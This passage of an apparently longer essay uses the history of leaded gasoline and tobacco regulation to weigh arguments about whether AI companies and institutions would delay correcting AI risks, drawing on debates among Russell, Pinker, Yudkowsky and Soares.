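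A company can also admit a danger and still resist being controlled. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that AI companies were warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign, as of September, that Anthropic was reining in its own work, though Amodei had also called for government regulation. If these critics are right, the worry about control applies even to companies that don't hire sympathetic scientists.

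### Collections of precedents

Recent essays have added more precedents, but the essays don't all support the same warning. *We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies and refers readers to the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Guest, a cognitive scientist, argues that companies have lied many times to sell products and that AI companies are probably misleading people knowingly. This sounds like the charge of denial, but Guest also warns that the public is wrong to believe computers can be intelligent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think people underestimate what AI will be able to do. The tobacco precedent can't settle which of them is right, since a dishonest company could hide a product's dangers or exaggerate its powers.

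Making Sense of the Death Race describes a slow correction that nobody opposed. By the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades despite extensive research. In the 1980s, anesthesiologists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the rate about a hundredfold. The delay probably occurred because they had been comparing themselves with surgeons and thought they were doing well. This supports the claim that experts get used to a risk, but it weakens the inference that a long delay means a powerful opponent.

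*The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) collects dangers that society decided to live with. Cars killed 39,254 Americans in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians, and have killed about four million since 1899. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used to ask students whether they would accept a gift from a malevolent god that made life more pleasant but killed a thousand young people a year. When nearly all refused, he asked how the gift differed from the car. The paper also mentions the first airmail service, which killed 32 of its roughly 230 pilots, or about one in seven. That rate is within Amodei's range for the risk AI poses to civilization, although the pilots had volunteered.

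### Customers, governments and the size of the harm

The car suggests a reply to Russell's claim about fossil fuels. People bought the fuel to drive and heat their homes, and governments encouraged production, taxed it and in many countries owned the oil companies. If customers and states shared the choice, "outwitted" is too strong a word. Russell could answer that buyers had heard misleading claims about the climate, and that many of the people who will suffer most were too poor to buy much fuel or hadn't been born. The reply does weaken the picture of a machine outwitting humanity. But it doesn't make the precedent more reassuring for AI, because a product that customers love and governments want is hard to restrict even when nobody schemes to protect it.

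The psychologist Steven Pinker disputed the idea of a fixed objective with Russell in a 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute. Pinker said that even stupid artifacts have more than one goal. A car's designers make it fast, but they also install brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. This is a fair objection to stories in which engineers hand the planet to a machine with one careless instruction. However, American carmakers adopted the catalytic converter because the law limited exhaust fumes. Designers can be relied on to include brakes because brakes protect the buyer, but protecting everyone else has often required a law.

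Pinker and Russell also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Russell said that Chernobyl had shrunk the industry by a factor of ten or more, and that people lost the benefits because nobody had paid enough attention to the risks. That exaggerates the damage, since the world's nuclear output kept growing for years afterward. Pinker blamed fear of nuclear power. He said the accident killed only a fraction as many people as die every day from burning fossil fuels, and that more nuclear power would have done a lot to slow climate change. If he is right, part of the harm from climate change, Russell's favorite example, comes from excessive caution about nuclear power.

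Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have mostly attacked the size of its conclusion. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that some examples don't quite make sense. The title of Kraus (2025) states its objection: *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The history of leaded gasoline does little to answer such objections. Leaded gasoline harmed a great many children, but civilization carried on. The same history could easily have happened in a world where AI turns out to be harmless, so it is weak evidence that AI will lead to ruin.

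The corporate record can still be evidence about one of the conditions for an AI catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI capable of causing it, goals that lead the AI to do so, and institutions that fail to stop it in time. The record bears mainly on the institutions, so people could agree on the history of leaded gasoline and still disagree widely about the danger of AI. Say the record persuades two people to raise their probability that institutions would fail from 50% to 80%. If one of them puts the chance that the other two conditions are both met at 1%, that person's overall estimate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. If the other puts it at 50%, the estimate rises from 25% to 40%.

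## Leaded gasoline: how long correction took and what the delay cost

Early car engines knocked because some of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment under high pressure. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon of gasoline stopped the knock. The additive cost about a cent per gallon and let carmakers build more powerful engines. Everyone involved knew that lead was a poison, since it had crippled painters, printers and smelter workers for centuries.

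In October 1922, William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the assistant surgeon general at the US Public Health Service that leaded gasoline would be "a serious menace to the public health". Workers making the first batches had already been badly poisoned, and Clark thought that lead dust from exhaust would hang near the ground on busy streets. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, four months after this first credible warning.

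*A 'Gift of God'?*, a history by Rosner and Markowitz based largely on government archives, traces what happened to Clark's letter. The assistant surgeon general wanted the government to run experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and recommended relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked Pierre du Pont whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. (DuPont owned a large share of General Motors.) Midgley replied that the company had given the question very serious thought but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

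### Lead or alcohol

Alcohol could also stop engine knock. Kovarik estimates that a pint and a half of ethyl alcohol in a gallon of gasoline works about as well as three grams of tetraethyl lead. Midgley knew this. In October 1921 he drove from Dayton to a meeting of automotive engineers in Indianapolis on a blend with 30% alcohol, and told them that it burned cleanly and had "tremendous advantages". According to DuPont's later history of the business, General Motors first wanted lead partly to bring high-compression engines into general use, because those engines could switch to alcohol when the oil ran out. But once the companies had invested in lead, Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, publicly denied that any alternative existed.

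The extra cost of using alcohol instead of lead depends on which price estimate is used. In 1921 Midgley put the price of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, so a dose of a pint and a half would have cost about 37 cents. In 1925 the Ford Motor Company put the price at 10 to 20 cents a gallon, so the same dose would have cost two to four cents, compared with one cent for lead. Alcohol also replaces some of the gasoline, so on Ford's figures drivers would hardly have noticed the difference. It would have mattered to General Motors, because Midgley expected lead to bring in three cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, or $36 million a year.

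The companies involved have called Kovarik's account a distorted interpretation, and other historians accepted that the modern car needed lead. The best evidence for his account is a Commerce Department report from May 1925, which found that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used anti-knock blends, mostly with alcohol. This shows the alternative worked, but not that it would have been cheap enough for the whole American market.

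### The refinery deaths and New York's ban

In 1924, General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell tetraethyl lead as a gasoline additive. In late October, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of the 49 people in the plant's tetraethyl lead unit, five died within days and 35 others had tremors, palsies or other severe symptoms. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at a DuPont plant and at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton. The following spring, a labor activist counted 11 deaths across the three sites, while Kovarik puts the total at 19.

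New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other cities and states banned leaded gasoline, and New York City's ban lasted more than three years. These first binding rules came only two years after Clark's warning, and local officials imposed some of them within days of the deaths. People later forgot these bans. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although it had covered its own city's ban sixty years earlier.

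The companies already had a study to answer with. General Motors had paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to engine exhaust, and by August 1924 the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication. The Bureau avoided the word "lead" in its internal letters. It released its findings the day after the fifth Bayway victim died, and reported that a dangerous buildup of lead in the streets seemed unlikely. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's top authorities on lead poisoning, pointed out that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and hadn't let lead dust accumulate. The experiment had therefore left out the main hazard, the dust Clark had warned about.

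### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General called industry, labor and public health experts to Washington on May 20, 1925. The companies argued that the country's industrial progress required leaded gasoline, that every innovation carries risks, and that careless workers had caused the deaths. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Some participants had expected several days of discussion that would include people who claimed to have safer additives, but the meeting ended after one day, before those people had spoken.

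Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down General Motors' offer to study the additive because he wanted more independence, made the most famous prediction in the case. He said that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline "before the public and the government awaken to the situation". Most accounts place this remark at the conference, but Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, traces it to a speech that Henderson gave to safety engineers a month earlier. At the conference he explained that the poisoning would be hard to notice because inhaled lead produces different symptoms from swallowed lead. He thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognize a mild case.

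Much of the dispute was over who had the burden of proof. Henderson complained in a letter that the authorities had never prohibited anything until it "was proved to have killed a number of people". He wanted companies to prove a substance like this harmless before selling it widely. But most of the public health officials at the meeting thought it unfair to ban a useful product without definite proof that it endangered the public. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that if the fuel were dangerous, 27 months of sales should already have poisoned some people. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. He had written privately a week earlier that he agreed with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead, but that he feared human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

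Ethyl ended the day by suspending sales until a committee of university scientists could investigate. Hamilton thought her side had won. The committee took seven months and examined 252 men in Ohio. It compared 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline with 36 who didn't, and 57 garage and filling station workers who handled it with 21 who didn't. The remaining 61 worked in factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban.

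The study could not have detected what Henderson feared. It examined no children, and nobody in it had used the fuel for more than about two years. One member estimated exposure on the street from an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Later measurements in cities found far more lead. The committee warned that wider use might create quite different conditions and urged Congress to fund further research under the Surgeon General, but Congress never did. Sales resumed, and the Public Health Service set a voluntary limit that Ethyl readily accepted. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticizing leaded gasoline as unsafe.

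### Forty years of Robert Kehoe

For roughly the next forty years, almost everything scientists knew about lead in gasoline came from Robert Kehoe and his colleagues. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati, where he ran a laboratory founded with a $130,000 gift from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He wrote that the studies the committee wanted should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned".

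Kehoe argued that people naturally absorb lead, that the body has ways of getting rid of it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years, and watched for symptoms that a doctor could see. He settled on 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children.

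The first claim rested on a mistake about control groups. Kehoe compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. The second group also had lead in their bodies but seemed well, so he concluded that some lead was normal and harmless. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing lead. Kehoe then went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too, in the food, on the utensils and in the villagers' excrement. He thought this settled the matter, but when both groups have absorbed lead, comparing them can only show the effect of the difference in their exposure, not any harm they share.

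His standard of proof also protected the product because critics had to show that lead from gasoline had made identifiable people visibly ill, and almost the only laboratory with the money to look for such people belonged to the industry. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers found behavior problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. The lead industry offered him research money and, when he refused it, threatened to sue.

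Some of the delay came from slow science rather than manufactured doubt. Kehoe may have believed what he said, and before the 1940s no instrument could measure the small amounts of lead that mattered most. But poor instruments do not explain why the government failed to pay for the independent, long-term studies that the 1926 committee had asked for.

### Patterson, Needleman and the first limits

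Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. Patterson was trying to date the Earth by measuring tiny amounts of lead in rocks and meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, which let him distinguish natural lead from lead that people had added. He and his colleagues measured fish from the deep Pacific, ancient mummies and dated layers of Greenland ice. They concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors.

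Patterson published his argument in 1965. He wanted scientists to call the usual lead level "typical" instead of "normal", because a level that everyone shares can still be harmful. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson's measurements held up, but soon after publication he lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and members of his university's board pressed for his dismissal.

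Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician and psychiatrist, supplied the evidence about children. Blood mostly shows recent exposure to lead, but teeth store lead for years, so Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren near Boston. They compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. None of the children had ever been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead children had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the low-lead children. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the family characteristics they thought most likely to explain it. Among the whole group, teachers reported more distraction and disorganization the more lead a child's teeth contained.

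The industry dismissed a gap of that size as insignificant. It may be insignificant for one child, but a small shift in the average greatly changes how many people have very low or very high scores. If a population's average IQ falls from 100 to 95, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to about 1%. A scientist who worked with the lead industry later accused Needleman of manipulating data, and a law firm that represented Ethyl prompted a second inquiry in 1991. Both inquiries ended in his favor.

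Patterson and Needleman deserve only part of the credit for getting lead out of gasoline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits in December 1973, before Needleman published his study of teeth in 1979, and it chose not to base them on Patterson's work. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting those limits as newly hired EPA employees. They thought Patterson was probably right, but they couldn't determine from his results how much lead to allow in a gallon, and they feared that a successful attack on him in court would overturn the rule. They relied instead on a broad set of less famous studies on lead in roadside dirt and household dust, which young children swallow.

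Bridbord and Hanson say that the rule almost didn't happen. The federal departments of health, commerce and transportation opposed it. Motorists were lining up for fuel during the Arab oil embargo, and the industry advertised that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had to sue to make the EPA decide. One senior official called Bridbord and Hanson sacrificial lambs, and they think colleagues left them alone mainly because nobody expected them to succeed.

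Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a three-judge panel struck the rule down. In March 1976 the full appeals court restored it, holding that the Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the EPA to act on a risk without first proving actual harm. Henderson had asked for a similar standard in 1925. Had the law still required that proof, the EPA would probably have lost.

### How much the catalytic converter did

The Clean Air Act also required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides by 90%. The best way to do that was a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that uses platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones, but lead ruins the platinum. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would install converters and that lead would have to be removed from gasoline. Ethyl's managers saw this as a betrayal.

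The correction of leaded gasoline was partly a by-product of a rule about other pollutants. Kovarik thinks regulators took health seriously but acted primarily to protect catalytic converters, which lead damages. Mielke also gives the converters as the reason, and finds this ironic. Bridbord and Hanson insist that the health rule mattered separately, though they have an obvious interest in saying so because it was their rule. They wanted it to cut lead faster than drivers would replace their old cars, and to guard against someone inventing a converter that tolerated lead.

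By a rough estimate from sales figures, catalytic converters account for well over half of the reduction in gasoline lead by the mid-1980s, and limits on lead itself account for the rest. In 1973 the average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead. New cars with converters arrived in 1975, and ten years later 40% of the gasoline sold was still leaded. If that 40% had kept its old lead content, the average over all gasoline would have been 0.88 grams, a fall of 60% from 1973. In January 1986 the EPA limited leaded gasoline to 0.1 grams per gallon, which brings the average down to 0.04 grams, 98% below the 1973 level. Without the limits, old cars would have gone on emitting large amounts of lead well into the 1990s.

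This calculation may still understate the converters' effect. Because of them, every refiner had to produce unleaded fuel and every large filling station had to sell it, which must have made the later limits much easier to pass. One of the most powerful companies in the country, which had defended lead, also now needed unleaded gasoline.

Germany removed most of the lead from its gasoline without relying on catalytic converters. On scientists' health advice, it cut the usual lead content from 0.6 to 0.4 grams per liter in 1972 and to 0.15 grams in 1976, a 75% reduction. Removing the rest did depend on converters. In 1983, after a public campaign about children's health, Britain asked the European Community to let it require unleaded gasoline. The first reaction was negative, but Germany had become alarmed about dying forests and wanted converters to reduce the air pollution partly responsible.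 Needleman and Gee report that a historian of European policy attributes the timing of the two concerns to pure chance.

So luck affected the timing, especially in Europe. But the converters were a result of a law that Congress passed to protect people's health from car exhaust, and the 1973 limits relied on the same law. A government that regulates a dangerous industry broadly has more chances to get lucky in this way.

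### What the delay cost

At the peak in the early 1970s, American cars emitted about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Estimates for Europe at about the same time range from 119,000 to 200,000 tons. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per deciliter in 1976 to 3.2 by 1991 and 2.0 by 2000. The 1976 average was well below Kehoe's threshold of 60 but well above the levels at which researchers now find harm. The share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 4% by the early 1990s.

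Cutting the lead in gasoline probably caused most of the drop in Americans' blood lead, but not all of it, because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during these years and paint contained less lead. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in gasoline fell by half and Americans' average blood lead fell by 37%. The two have also fallen together in many other countries.

The best-known estimate of IQ lost to lead comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They used blood lead measurements of 11,616 young children from national health surveys between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when no such surveys existed, they inferred blood lead from the amount of leaded gasoline Americans used. They then applied earlier findings on how IQ falls as blood lead rises. They estimated that Americans alive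 in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person, with most of the loss among people born between 1951 and 1980.

In 2024 the same three researchers applied a similar method to mental illness. Using published associations between childhood lead exposure and later symptoms, they attributed about 151 million cases of mental disorder to lead exposure over 75 years. One person can account for several of these cases. They estimated that lead raised the average American's overall tendency toward mental illness by a modest 0.13 standard deviations.

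These totals are less certain than they look. Most of the worst-affected generation were born before the surveys began, so their blood lead had to be estimated. The lead measured in the surveyed children came from paint, pipes and food as well as gasoline. The link between lead and IQ is well established, partly because an analysis that pooled seven long-term studies found a loss of about six points as blood lead rises from under 1 to 10 micrograms per deciliter. The link with mental illness has less evidence, and the researchers say their figure assumes the published associations are causal. Poverty may explain part of those associations, because poor families often lived near busy roads and poverty harms mental health in other ways too. Even if the true figures were half as large, the damage from lead would still be enormous.

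Removing lead cost much less than the industry had predicted. Its witnesses had warned that the rule endangered as many as 50 refineries, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that switching to other additives saved more than ten times as much in health care as it cost.

The damage to children's brains is mostly permanent, and the lead that fell on cities is still in the soil. Mielke found that inner-city soil in Baltimore contained far more lead than soil on the outskirts, and later found the same pattern in New Orleans. Flooding there after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 covered much of the contaminated ground with cleaner sediment, and children's blood lead levels fell afterward.

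### Sixty-three years, or ninety-nine

| Event | Date | Years after Clark's warning |
|---|---|---|
| New York City bans sales (later lifted) | 1924 | 2 |
| EPA issues the first national limits | December 1973 | 51 |
| Appeals court upholds them | March 1976 | 53 |
| EPA cuts the limit to 0.1 grams per gallon | January 1986 | 63 |
| US ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles | January 1996 | 73 |
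| Algeria, the last country, stops selling it for cars | July 2021 | 99 |

The United States corrected the harm with the 1986 limit on lead in gasoline, after a lag of 63 years. The 1996 ban removed only the last 0.6% of sales. The worldwide lag is harder to date because countries phased out lead over several decades. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the UN Environment Programme and the World Health Organization led the work to complete the phase-out.

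The lag is 21 years if we count from Patterson's paper in 1965 instead of from 1922. The earlier date is arguably too early because Clark predicted lead dust in the streets and a danger to health, but not lower IQs in children who seemed well, which no one could have shown in the 1920s. Counting from 1965 is a fair way to measure how quickly the government acted once it had strong independent evidence. It is a poor measure of the whole system, though, because the choice to leave research to the industry helped delay that evidence.

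People who find the corporate record reassuring can point out that the ban on leaded gasoline worked almost completely, even though a national fuel crisis strengthened the companies' case against it. Blood lead levels fell within a few years of the first limits, and the feared economic damage did not occur.

The warning was specific and came before the first sale, so in principle nearly all of the harm was avoidable. Two generations of children still grew up breathing lead. Yudkowsky and Soares use Midgley to show how people can deceive themselves about their own inventions, but the institutions around him seem more important. Officials stopped sales within days of the Bayway deaths, then let the fuel back on the market because of a seven-month study. Nobody outside the industry checked again for decades.

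Leaded gasoline doesn't fit the simplest version of either argument, that government acts too slowly or that society gradually learns to correct harms. Government acted quickly against leaded gasoline in 1924, so speed alone would not have prevented the harm. Society did not steadily learn from experience either, because by the 1970s the lawyers fighting over lead had never heard of the earlier bans. The two biggest changes between 1925 and 1976 were that scientists had public money to study lead and that the law no longer required proof of harm before the government could act. A government could arrange both in advance for another technology.

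### Leaded fuel in small aircraft

The 1996 ban applied only to road vehicles, and many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded gasoline. The EPA estimated that these aircraft emitted about 470 tons of lead in 2017. That is roughly a quarter of one percent of what cars emitted in the 1970s, but these aircraft are now the largest source of lead in American air.

In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its final plan to end the use of leaded aviation gasoline by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. The agency is testing three unleaded candidates and expects to finish in spring 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). It has set no firm schedule for the national changeover and will publish a revised plan in late 2027. None of the three manufacturers currently supports mixing its fuel with a competitor's, so a pilot on a cross-country flight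 might find only a competitor's fuel at the next airport. The FAA's deputy administrator has called the timetable aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*).

Offering an unleaded alternative hasn't been enough to end demand for leaded aviation fuel. Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years while also selling unleaded fuel, according to *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026).

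Caution is reasonable, since an engine failure is much more dangerous in the air than on a road. But small aircraft also have no catalytic converters, so no manufacturer needs the lead removed to make its own product work. If the FAA meets its target, the use of leaded aviation fuel outside Alaska will end 108 years after Clark's warning and 45 years after nearly all the lead was removed from gasoline for American cars.

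## Tobacco and asbestos: how much of the delay the companies caused

For about forty years, Robert Kehoe's laboratory did nearly all the research on lead in gasoline, so governments had little outside evidence to act on. By contrast, factory inspectors and independent scientists published early evidence that cigarettes and asbestos were harmful, but governments still took decades to restrict them.

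Tobacco and asbestos companies fought hard against correction, but it was also slow because the cancers take decades to appear, nicotine is addictive, builders badly wanted a fireproof material, and many honest experts doubted the first studies. Only the part of the delay that the companies caused supports Stuart Russell's view that a capable optimizer can hold off correction.

### The evidence of 1950

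Between 1922 and 1947, yearly deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust or dust from tarred roads. Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, tested the possible causes with a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't.

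Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients from twenty London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases. Each pair had the same sex and age group, and usually the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only two (0.3%) had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 (4.2%) of the 649 men without cancer. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a million tries. The odds of having lung cancer were about 14 times as high for the smokers:

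$\frac{647/2}{622/27} \approx 14$

That figure is rough because it depends on only two men, but the amounts people smoked fit the same explanation. Among the smokers, 26% of the men with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it. An American study by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, published earlier that year, had found a similar pattern in 605 men.

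Nearly 96% of the men without cancer had smoked too, which helps explain why the link had been so hard to notice. When almost everyone has had some exposure, people can't identify the cause from ordinary experience, as Clair Patterson later found with lead.

The first credible warning about smoking came no later than 1939, when a German doctor named Müller found only 3 nonsmokers among 86 men with lung cancer, compared with 14 among 86 healthy men. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists rarely cited this study or a similar one from 1943 until much later, partly because of the war. The companies therefore had little to do with the first eleven years of the correction lag, from 1939 to 1950.

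### Manufactured doubt, step by step

In December 1953, soon after newspapers reported that cigarette tar had caused tumors in mice, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had invited the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Documents that came out decades later show how the companies' method worked.

On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The archived text, *Jan. 4, 1954*, lists 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They didn't claim to have refuted the evidence against cigarettes, but said that authorities disagreed about the causes of lung cancer and that nobody had proved cigarettes were one of them. They also pledged to pay for research.

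The companies then set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do the research. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee's scientific chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in a 1960 court case that it had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey of the scientists the committee had funded, only one in six said that their work had anything to do with smoking and health. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes how company lawyers helped choose the projects.

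The tobacco committee had a predecessor in the research foundation that the sugar industry created in 1943, and in 1954 the committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts.

The companies also gave the press reasons to keep doubting. Hill & Knowlton published a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns" and helped with books such as *Go Ahead and Smoke*, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. The item about the nuns could have been true, because smoking can cause most lung cancer without causing all of it, but a hurried reader might not notice the difference.

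The companies kept their own evidence private. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1962 his colleague Alan Rodgman wrote that the company had left many findings unpublished, partly because they concerned substances that cause or promote cancer.

An unsigned 1969 proposal from Brown & Williamson stated the goal plainly: "Doubt is our product". It called doubt the best way to compete with the facts about smoking and disease already in the public's mind. (SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the passage.) In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying group, wrote that the strategy for nearly twenty years had been to create doubt about the danger "without actually denying" it. He thought this had worked in court and in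 politics but was failing with the public. He wanted to offer people other explanations, such as the idea that smokers differ from nonsmokers in ways that make them prone to cancer. Ronald Fisher had defended a version of that idea in the 1950s.

Casting doubt on the science is an efficient method because doubt helps whoever is already selling the product. Legislatures need to be convinced before they pass a law, and juries before they award damages, but cigarettes stay on sale even if nobody is convinced. So the companies only had to keep the scientific argument going, which costs much less than winning it. Other industries, including oil, later adopted the method.

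### Doubts that nobody paid for

The companies did not cause all the hesitation of the 1950s. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun 2005) reports that Doll was surprised by the "great reluctance" of most doctors and cancer researchers to accept his and Hill's conclusions. According to *Medicine and the Public*, earlier statistical work linking smoking to lung cancer had carried little weight in Britain because many doctors did not yet accept correlations as a legitimate way to explain a disease. This reluctance came three years before the Plaza meeting, so it was not the work of Hill & Knowlton.

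Scientists who did accept the link often softened it by blaming only "excessive" smoking, and few smokers think of their own smoking as excessive. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* shows how often they did this. Wynder and Graham used the word in 1950, as did Leroy Burney, the US Surgeon General, when he testified in 1957 that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

The doubters also wanted studies that followed healthy people over time, which take years. The Surgeon General's committee had seven such studies by the time it published its report in January 1964. On average, smokers in those studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths. The company had compared its own workers, many of them heavy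 smokers, with the general public. But people with jobs are healthier on average than the public, which includes people too ill to work, and the company hadn't recorded which workers smoked. The industry could not easily call the committee biased, because the Surgeon General had let the industry veto any proposed member.

Honest doubt therefore explains some of the fourteen years between Doll and Hill's paper and the 1964 report, but probably not all of them. A study group formed by the US Public Health Service in 1956 had already concluded that "excessive" smoking causes lung cancer, and after that scientific doubt was no longer the main cause of the delay.

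### Governments that believed the evidence and waited

Australia is a good test of whether the doubt the companies spread held governments back. In May 1960 the health minister, Donald Cameron, asked the cabinet what to say about new findings that linked cigarettes to cancer. He announced that the findings came from "the highest medical authorities" but that smoking was a matter for "private decision". Three years later, with more evidence available, the cabinet left any action to the states. *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60* recounts both decisions. The ministers did almost nothing even though they did not publicly dispute the science.

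West Germany had even less excuse for delay, since German scientists had published the earliest strong evidence. But the cigarette industry had gained a lot of practice fighting the Nazi government's campaigns against smoking. After the war, the industry persuaded the new government to treat tobacco as an important part of economic policy, according to *Inhaling Democracy*. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, the United States in 1971, West Germany in 1975 and Australia in 1976.

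Governments also had their own financial reasons to wait, and they could delay a correction without any help from a private company. Tobacco taxes supplied more than a tenth of the British government's revenue in the 1950s. The French, Italian and Japanese states sold cigarettes themselves, and those countries were not noticeably quicker to act. China's state tobacco company now makes nearly half the world's cigarettes.

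American officials trusted the industry for longer than they should have. The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan a less hazardous cigarette, assuming that they wanted to sell one. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, blames government, universities and health organizations for preferring endless research to action. It also traces that habit to the companies' decision in 1954 to pay for research, which makes these institutions' share of the delay hard to separate from the companies' share. Officials who wait ten years because a company persuaded them that they needed more studies have made a mistake, but the delay is also the result the company was paying for.

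Addiction would have slowed the decline in smoking whatever the companies did. British doctors understood the evidence better than most people and quit sooner than other men, so clearer information probably would have saved many lives. But many doctors kept smoking for years. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that the share of British men who smoked fell from 80% in 1950 to less than 30% by 2005.

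### What leaks and lawsuits did to the cigarette companies

Smokers began suing American cigarette companies in 1954, but for four decades no smoker won damages that held up on appeal. Jurors mostly thought that people who chose to smoke were responsible for the result. The warning label that Congress required from 1966 helped the companies, because they could argue that smokers had known the risk.

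In April 1994, seven chief executives swore before Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The next month, a box of 4,000 pages of internal papers from Brown & Williamson arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The sender called himself "Mr. Butts", according to UC Press' *The Cigarette Papers*. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm the company employed, had secretly copied papers like these. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, then described its practices in testimony and on television. In July 1995, a medical journal published the first analyses of the papers, beginning with *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

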